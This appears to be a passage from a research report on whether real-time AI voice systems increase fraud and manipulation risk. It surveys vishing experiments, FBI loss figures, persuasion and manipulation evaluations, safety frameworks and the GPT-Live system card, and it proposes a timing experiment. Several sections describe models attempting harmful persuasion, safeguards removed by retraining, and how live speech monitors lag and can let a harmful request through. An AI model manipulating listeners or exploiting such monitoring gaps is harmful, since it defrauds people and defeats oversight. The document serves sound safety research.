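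The study used recordings to test a threat that comes from live calls. A person listening to a recording can't ask which hospital the sister is in, and the caller can't calm them down or change the story. The study could therefore underestimate a good live caller or overestimate a bad one. It also measured what people said they would do, with no money at stake and plenty of time to think. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which people heard the same scam scripts from human and AI voices and judged which were which.

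ScamAgent is a research system that runs a scam over several turns and adapts to what the victim says. But its victims were simulated by models, which, unlike people, have no savings to lose or relatives to call.

### People who answered automated calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a live test. The researchers couldn't ethically trick people out of real secrets, so they paid 240 adults to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant received three phone calls without being told that the caller was an AI. Two of the calls were harmless. In the third, the caller tried to get something the secretary should have protected, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number.

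| Warning given to participants | People who gave the information |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to be professional | 77% |
| Strongest, including news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 33% |
| Average across all four levels of warning | 52% |

The system was a cascade and replied slowly, taking more than 2.1 seconds on average in a quarter of the calls. When the researchers later revealed that the callers were machines, 82% of people said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some probably claimed to have noticed sooner than they did, but many complained of delays, interruptions or an odd way of speaking.

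This counts against the idea that an automated caller needs human timing, or has to pass for a person, to get information out of anyone. Legitimate businesses already use automated callers, so people may see nothing wrong with answering one. That wouldn't apply to a machine posing as someone's nephew. Better voices may still help, since people who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have given the information away. But Figueiredo and colleagues didn't compare the same system at different speeds, so they can't tell how much the delays reduced its success.

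The high success rates probably don't apply to real life, because the secrets were invented and the participants' job was to help callers. The study also had no human caller or fixed message for comparison. Of the 116 people who didn't give the information, 48 stalled, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Participants thought of this themselves, and it is close to the callback rule that protects real companies.

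### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints about internet crime, recorded 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and losses of about $893 million. Investment scams accounted for 71% of those losses.

| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
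| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support and government impersonation | $27 million | $2,933 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

These totals mix different kinds of deception. The FBI's investment scam category includes AI-written chats, fake celebrity endorsements and fake video calls. Business email fraud can involve an AI-written email or a cloned voice. The figures don't separate typed messages, recordings and live conversations. Victims also reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, where a cloned voice imitates a loved one, but these could involve a voicemail, a live AI or a human speaking through voice-changing software.

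Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. The FBI acknowledges that some won't recognise it, while others will mistake a human caller for AI, as listeners in the voice phishing study did more than half the time. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for online crime as a whole exceeds the FBI's by roughly the same ratio. Scaling up in this way can account for people who never report a fraud, but not for those who report one without realising that AI was involved.

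The third row of the table is the most relevant to live speech, because the FBI classes tech support and government impersonation scams as call-centre fraud. Only about 1% of complaints in these two categories mentioned AI, yet combined losses rose 57%, from $1.87 billion in 2024 to $2.93 billion in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from a 50% rise in the number of complaints, while the average loss per complaint rose only from about $35,000 to $36,600.

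The complaint figures fit both the reach view and the threshold view, because they don't show whether scammers called more people or persuaded a larger share of them. They also predate GPT-Live, Seeduplex and the other full-duplex systems released in 2026, so they can't rule out a later jump.

### Was the Hong Kong video meeting live?

The most famous video deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then transferred about $25 million. Roberts (2024) reported in Fortune that everyone else on the call was an AI-generated replica. An article in the AI Incident Database describes the call as a "live video conference".

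Hong Kong police said in February 2024 that they believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives beforehand and used AI to add fake voices. If so, the case shows that a recording can deceive people in a live meeting, where they expect a conversation, as long as nobody asks it a question. The case isn't evidence that AI could answer questions convincingly on video in 2024, though people often cite it that way.

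Fake job interviews are a better example of live deception. The FBI describes applicants whose lips don't quite match their voices, or whose coughs are heard but not seen on screen. A person seems to be doing the talking, adapting and timing their replies, while AI creates the false identity by changing how they sound or look. The financial losses are fairly small, but the FBI says the usual aim is access to a company's computer network, which loss figures largely don't measure.

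### Who does the talking in organised fraud

The threshold view's argument about labour assumes that AI can take over the human caller's job. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) covers a talk that Eric Huber, who tracks criminal groups for TD Bank, gave at the Black Hat security conference that August. Huber demonstrated software from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force thousands of trafficked people to befriend strangers online and sell them fake investments. The software translates messages, suggests replies and keeps track of victims. Huber stressed that it helps "some poor person do the scamming" rather than automating the attacks.

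C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates criminal networks, reached a similar conclusion with the Associated Press after interviewing scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. They found that companies had built leading AI models into the scammers' everyday tools, which let the gangs operate on a much larger scale. AI can therefore greatly increase fraud even when a human still handles every conversation.

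A third source, SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, reports on a study by Ariana Mirian of the security company BeeSafe AI, who had AI personas pose as potential victims. The personas held more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted about a week on average. Mirian saw little sign of AI on the scammers' side and concluded that most of them were still human. The study covers scams that begin with a message, so it doesn't measure how many scam phone calls AI makes.

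Mirian also found that the scammers never wanted a one-on-one voice conversation, perhaps because it would reveal poor English or a distant location. This is some of the best field evidence for the threshold view, because a fluent AI voice would remove that obstacle. However, scams of this type cost Americans at least $7.2 billion in 2025, according to Witts, so the gangs can evidently make a lot of money without speaking to anyone. It is unclear how much more they would make with calls, or whether calls would make victims more likely to notice something wrong.

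Huber's talk also covered tools for fooling identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. These checks often ask customers for a short video to prove they are real people. Seals (2026) explains in *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* that the newer tools can fake both the video and the follow-up photographs. To pass these checks, a fake has to respond to requests, but it doesn't have to hold a conversation or match human timing.

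Seals also cites an Interpol estimate that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. AI may not have caused all of that difference, since the gangs that adopt it first may also be the best organised.

### What a call costs

In the 2024 experiment with the invented company, the average scam call lasted 109 seconds and cost 39 cents, mostly for the synthetic voice, compared with the 50 cents assumed earlier for an AI conversation. Each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned people. Real scam calls would succeed much less often. If one in 1,000 worked, each success would cost $390, about 1% of the average loss in the FBI's call-centre complaints, although a scammer would probably need more than one short call to cause a loss that large.

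It is less clear how much AI saves compared with a human caller. The voice phishing study estimated that a scammer paying US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the best AI voices would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. But gangs took billions of dollars through call-centre fraud in 2025, so they must have paid less or got better results. The 2024 system cost 39 cents for 109 seconds, or about $13 per hour of talking. If a gang's worker costs $3 an hour, that system was more than four times as expensive. At the five cents a minute that OpenAI charges for GPT-Live-1, an AI caller would cost about $3 an hour plus the cost of the reasoning model, which is roughly the same as the worker.

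Mass dialling doesn't need a language model either. In *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (2026), a ComNews opinion piece on phone fraud in Russia, the AI systems architect Evgeny Orlov points out that ordinary telephone equipment can already call a thousand numbers at once. These calls are meant to find the few people who pick up and stay on the line. Human scammers therefore spend most of their time on those people, so there is less wasted labour for AI to save.

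AI would still have advantages that an hourly rate doesn't measure. A gang could add thousands of callers in a day, in any language its model supports, without recruiting or imprisoning anyone. This could matter most to small groups without a compound or call centre. None of the 2026 evidence described here documents criminals running fully automated calls on that scale, but such calls would be hard to identify from victims' reports.

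Defenders already use automated conversation at scale. Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* reports that bots used by banks and telecom companies have kept scammers occupied in 2.5 million conversations, which works out to about three and a half minutes each. This works because a human scammer can't talk to a victim while talking to a bot. If the scammer were also an AI, a conversation of that length would cost its operators less than 20 cents at GPT-Live-1's basic rate, and the AI could call the next person at the same time.

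## How dangerous-capability evaluations test interaction

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause a specified kind of serious harm, usually to inform a decision about releasing it. Most evaluations of persuasion and deception use text, and many use a second AI as the target. Developers have rarely measured how much a model can influence people in live speech, so if speech made AI much better at deceiving people, most existing tests would not detect it.

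| Type of test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, rated by people | Whether the model writes convincing arguments | Adaptation, voice and timing |
| Model against a simulated person | Whether the model will try to persuade, and how | Whether a real person would give in |
| Typed chat with people | Changes in people's beliefs and choices | Voice and human timing |
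| Live speech with people | The combined effect of adaptation, voice and timing | Harms too serious to risk on volunteers |

OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4o is the only developer test described here that reached the last level. In that test, the model's voice shifted party preferences less than human speakers did.

### Models persuading models

OpenAI built two tests that need no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model, which has an imaginary $100, into donating some of it. In MakeMeSay, the first model has to get the second to say a secret codeword, and the second must not notice the trick. If the codeword were "umbrella", the first model might steer the conversation towards rainy holidays.

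In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted these and seven other automated tests and ran them all on the same 15 models. More capable models tended to do better at MakeMeSay, but not at MakeMePay. One reason is that some of them refused to play. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero.

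A model with a strong ability can therefore still score low. In another of the nine tests, models had to write paragraphs supporting a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the other model 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the 15 models. Anyone who bypassed its safeguards would get paragraphs that persuade at the 91% rate.

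The tests also rank models' persuasiveness differently. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Leaving out refusals raised it only to 0.34. Among the five frontier models it was 0.00, so the choice of test could largely determine which frontier model looks most dangerous.

These results provide little evidence about live conversation. A text model playing the target receives the same words whether a reply takes a fifth of a second or a minute, so the speed of the exchange can't put pressure on it, and it has no relatives whose voices it could recognise. Dementaviciute and colleagues also note that automated scores match human judgements well when they grade arguments, but less consistently when they are used to estimate changes in belief or behaviour.

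Putting a person in the target's place isn't hard. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a version of MakeMePay in which people chat with the AI for up to ten rounds. They are given an imaginary $100, told not to part with it easily, and can't finalise a decision before round seven. That rule gives the AI time to persuade them, whereas someone on a real scam call can hang up after ten seconds.

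### Whether a model will try

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures only whether a model attempts to persuade, not whether it succeeds. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had models talk to a user simulated by another model about 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether to kidnap people for ransom. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The researchers measured attempts because trials with people are expensive and hard to justify on harmful topics, and because they don't trust simulated users to change their minds realistically.

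In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, a cautious model, attempted persuasion on around 30% of the clearly harmful topics. Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

Gemini 3 Pro made the attempt about 90% of the time on a low reasoning setting and about 25% on a high one, while the other two models stayed near zero on both. A live voice model has to start talking almost at once, so a refusal rate measured with long reasoning may not carry over to speech.

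Willingness matters most for models that a company controls. GPT-4o almost never refused after Kowal and colleagues retrained it to remove its safeguards, and a criminal can retrain a downloaded model in the same way.

### Typed chat with people

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google tested whether its first Gemini models could persuade or deceive human participants in one-on-one conversations. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of such tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In typed chat, the models tried to get people to like them, give away a bonus, click a suspicious link, and believe a wrong answer to a factual question. Across all the dangers they tested, the researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but did see early warning signs.

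The harmful-manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues is much larger, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health supplements. Some people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others chatted with a model that had the same goal but no such instructions. The control group read one-sided information cards.

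The researchers used an AI judge to check the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulation, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. They also recorded whether people changed their views and whether people acted on those views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The model told to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model not told to. On policy topics, the two versions were about equally successful, and both beat the cards on three of the four measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, perhaps because the model used them when people were resisting. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how many people a model will sway, which is a problem for any test that measures only attempts.

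Results also varied by subject. Compared with the cards, the AI did best on investment and worst on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. A test about politics may therefore be a poor guide to how well an AI caller could carry out investment fraud, the type of fraud with the largest losses in the FBI's figures.

Small samples can make the results of such tests look more reassuring than they are. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation among other risks. According to Kowal and colleagues, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. They point out that the odds of people switching sides had more than doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but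 the error bars were so wide that the difference could have been chance, which is a reason to test more people.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only text. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind will next study how audio, video and image inputs affect manipulation. A model that can hear hesitation in a person's voice could adapt better, but a study of inputs alone wouldn't show how the model's own voice or timing affects the listener.

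### Three kinds of influence

According to Gausen, the UK AI Security Institute divides influence into three capabilities: deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking means encouraging people to treat the system as a social partner. The three often work together. For example, a system can use the trust it has built to make a lie easier to believe.

To test deception, the institute had 16,000 people play games that gave them a reason to keep a secret if their partner was an AI. Gausen describes the AI systems as superhuman at getting the secret out of players. To test relationship-seeking, 3,500 people used systems with different levels of social warmth for a month. They came to enjoy the conversations less but want them more, and they grew most attached to moderately warm systems, not the warmest.

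Testing capabilities separately is useful because speech may affect each one differently. A voice might not make a policy argument much more persuasive, as the information view predicts, but it could still help a system pass for a person or keep someone company. Testing only political persuasion would miss both effects.

### What the frameworks require

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its releases. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

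- There is a plausible path to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

Persuasion isn't among the framework's research categories either, though one category mentions social engineering (tricking people to gain access) and another covers models that use deception to undermine their own safeguards. The framework therefore addresses an AI that misleads its auditor but has no category for one that misleads the public.

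Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by restricting political uses of its models and monitoring for abuse. One outside safety researcher told them this was reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and harder to define than a risk such as help with a biological attack. But Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, traces persuasion's removal to the fifth criterion and replies that people might be unable to stop or undo mass persuasion once it had begun.

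OpenAI's argument for monitoring is strongest for long influence campaigns on its own products, because these campaigns leave records to investigate. It is weaker for a scam call that ends in two minutes, and monitoring does not help against a downloaded model. But live phone fraud would fall far below the framework's bar for severity anyway. The call-centre fraud losses the FBI recorded for 2025 are around a hundredth of what "hundreds of billions" implies.

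Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added the exploratory manipulation level described earlier, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google accepts part of the same reasoning, arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It takes this as a reason to avoid very costly security for such models, but not to stop testing them.

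The current version, from April 2026, also has lower "tracked" levels meant to catch less extreme risks, but none for manipulation. When Google decides whether an updated model needs a full new assessment, it considers, among other things, the model's modality (whether it works with text, sound or images). A new voice mode could therefore prompt fresh testing, but the framework doesn't guarantee it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

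European rules give developers another reason to assess manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by committing developers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. While the code was being drafted, some members of the European Parliament complained that one version made tests for disinformation optional.

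A company can, however, assess a risk without testing people before release. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the code and with Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and again argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its definition of the risk emphasises influence operations and election interference, so it doesn't clearly cover fraud against individuals.

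### What OpenAI tested in GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report published with GPT-Live, shows how one developer evaluates a live system. It includes two new sets of audio-based tests.

The first uses real recordings from people who agreed to share them. OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and judged whether it was safe. The second uses prompts that OpenAI wrote to probe difficult cases and then converted into speech. Higher scores are better.

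| Category | Older voice model, real recordings | GPT-Live-1, real recordings | Older voice model, written prompts | GPT-Live-1, written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The remaining categories are sexual content and personal data, plus hate and gore in the second set. These scores don't show how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. OpenAI also built the first set around cases that the older models had handled badly, so the comparison probably overstates the new model's improvement.

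The tests score only the model's words. They would catch a model that explains how to commit a crime, but the same words would get the same score whether the voice was calm or rushed. Emotional reliance is the category closest to manipulation. It is also the only one in which GPT-Live-1 did worse than its predecessor on real recordings, though the drop could be due to chance.

OpenAI also hired outside testers to join its own staff in red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They worked in several languages with the external safeguards switched off, so only the model's own training could block their attacks. Their topics included impersonation as well as "scams and manipulation". OpenAI reports that the model already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation, and that later rounds confirmed its fixes for other problems. It doesn't report how many scams the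 testers attempted or how many succeeded.

The report does not measure how far GPT-Live can change people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI's review under the Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but left out persuasion because the framework no longer listed it. OpenAI therefore published less about GPT-Live's persuasiveness than it had about GPT-4o's, even though the newer system has more natural timing and far better access to facts.

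A forecaster can't use the release as evidence that GPT-Live is or isn't dangerously persuasive. OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish.

### Checking speech while someone is listening

OpenAI relies partly on safeguards that act during a call. Its systems check what the person says and what the model produces. OpenAI says the systems can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message, or end the call.

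A company can check a typed reply before the user sees it and block it if it fails. A two-second check only makes the user wait slightly longer. With speech, the company can hold back the audio until the check finishes, but a two-second delay ruins the timing of the model's reply. It can instead let the model talk while the check runs a moment behind, but at 150 words a minute, the listener would hear about five words during a two-second check, which is enough for a request like "now read me the code".

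The problem is worst for full-duplex models. With a cascade, the company can check the end of the written answer while the listener is still hearing the beginning. A full-duplex model decides what to say moment by moment, partly in response to the person, so the rest of its sentence may not exist yet. Delegating to a slower model helps a little, because that model's answer arrives as text that software could check before the voice model uses it.

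Manipulation is also hard to recognise from a few words. A real bank and a fraudster might both say "someone is trying to use your card" and "please stay on the line". The difference may appear only when the caller asks for a password, or it may depend on facts outside the call, such as whether the caller works for the bank.

A cautious checker would interrupt many innocent people. Suppose an AI speaks 50 sentences in a ten-minute call, and the checker wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000. About 5% of harmless calls would then have a false alarm. In typed chat, a slower second check could clear most false alarms before the user noticed. On a call, the model has to keep talking or fall silent while the second check runs.

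### An experiment that would isolate live timing

No study described so far has changed only the speed of a live voice. An experiment with five groups could do this and also separate the effect of timing from the effects of adaptation and of the voice itself.

| Group | Does the AI adapt? | Delay before each reply | How people receive the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static message | No | Does not apply | Text |
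| Slowed text | Yes | 20 seconds | Text |
| Fast text | Yes | 2 seconds | Text |
| Slower speech | Yes | 2 seconds | Voice |
| Faster speech | Yes | 0.4 seconds | Voice |

Neighbouring rows differ in one main factor. Comparing faster with slower speech shows the effect of timing on a call. Slower speech and fast text have the same delay, so comparing them shows the effect of a voice. Comparing the two text groups shows whether delay matters in typing, and comparing fast text with the static message shows the effect of adaptation.

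To keep the content equal, the same model would choose from the same dozen claims in every group and use about the same number of words. Text would appear at 150 words a minute, the pace of speech, so that it didn't deliver words faster than speech. People in the static group would read the AI's side of someone else's conversation. The researchers would tell all participants that they were dealing with an AI, so that its apparent identity was the same in every group.

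The groups would still differ in other ways. With six replies, the slowed text conversation would last nearly two minutes longer than the fast one. People also say more when they speak than when they type, which gives the AI more to respond to. And because many people would rather type, the researchers should assign groups only after everyone has agreed to speak and passed a microphone test. Otherwise, some people could drop out of the speech groups, leaving them with a different mix of people from the text groups.

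The earlier estimate put spoken AI up to about two points behind typed AI on the 0–100 scale, so the experiment should be able to detect a difference of that size. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Five groups would need about 7,850 people, fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

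Halving the target to 1 point would quadruple each group to about 6,270. Correcting for four comparisons instead of one would raise the original number to about 2,230. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce the number needed. If the 20 points describe people's final scores, and those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their starting ones, the adjustment would cut it roughly in half.

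A result near zero would also be informative. With 1,570 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate, so if faster speech showed no advantage, a benefit of 2 points would be unlikely.

Testing only two speech delays can't show whether there is a threshold, however. If people moved 2 points further with a 0.4-second delay than with a 2-second delay, the effect might have grown steadily as the delay shrank, or appeared all at once below half a second. Distinguishing these would take at least one more group, with a delay of perhaps one second, and preferably several more.

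### What it would cost, and what it shouldn't do

The basic version would be cheap for an AI company, at around $55,000 before the researchers' time and the other model costs. Paying each participant $12 an hour for 25 minutes would cost about $39,000, and a recruitment fee of a third would add $13,000. Fourteen minutes of GPT-Live-1 for each of the 3,140 people in the speech groups would add about $2,200 at its basic rate.

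Ethics limit what researchers can test more than money does. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they invented the investment funds and supplements and told participants the truth afterwards. The same approach would work for opinions on a minor policy. Researchers could also include a harmless false claim, check how many participants believed it, and correct it before the participants leave.

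Fraud is harder to study because it depends on a person's real fears and on taking them by surprise. Calling strangers in the cloned voice of one of their relatives could terrify them, even if nobody took their money. The voice phishing study avoided this by using recordings, so it did not test live contact.

One compromise might be to test employees who agree to receive a few calls over several months without knowing when. Researchers could randomly vary the caller's reply speed. The calls would ask for worthless test credentials, never real passwords, and would end with an explanation. Participants would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the success rates would likely be lower than in real attacks. The comparison between speeds would still be fair, as long as everyone had received the same warning.
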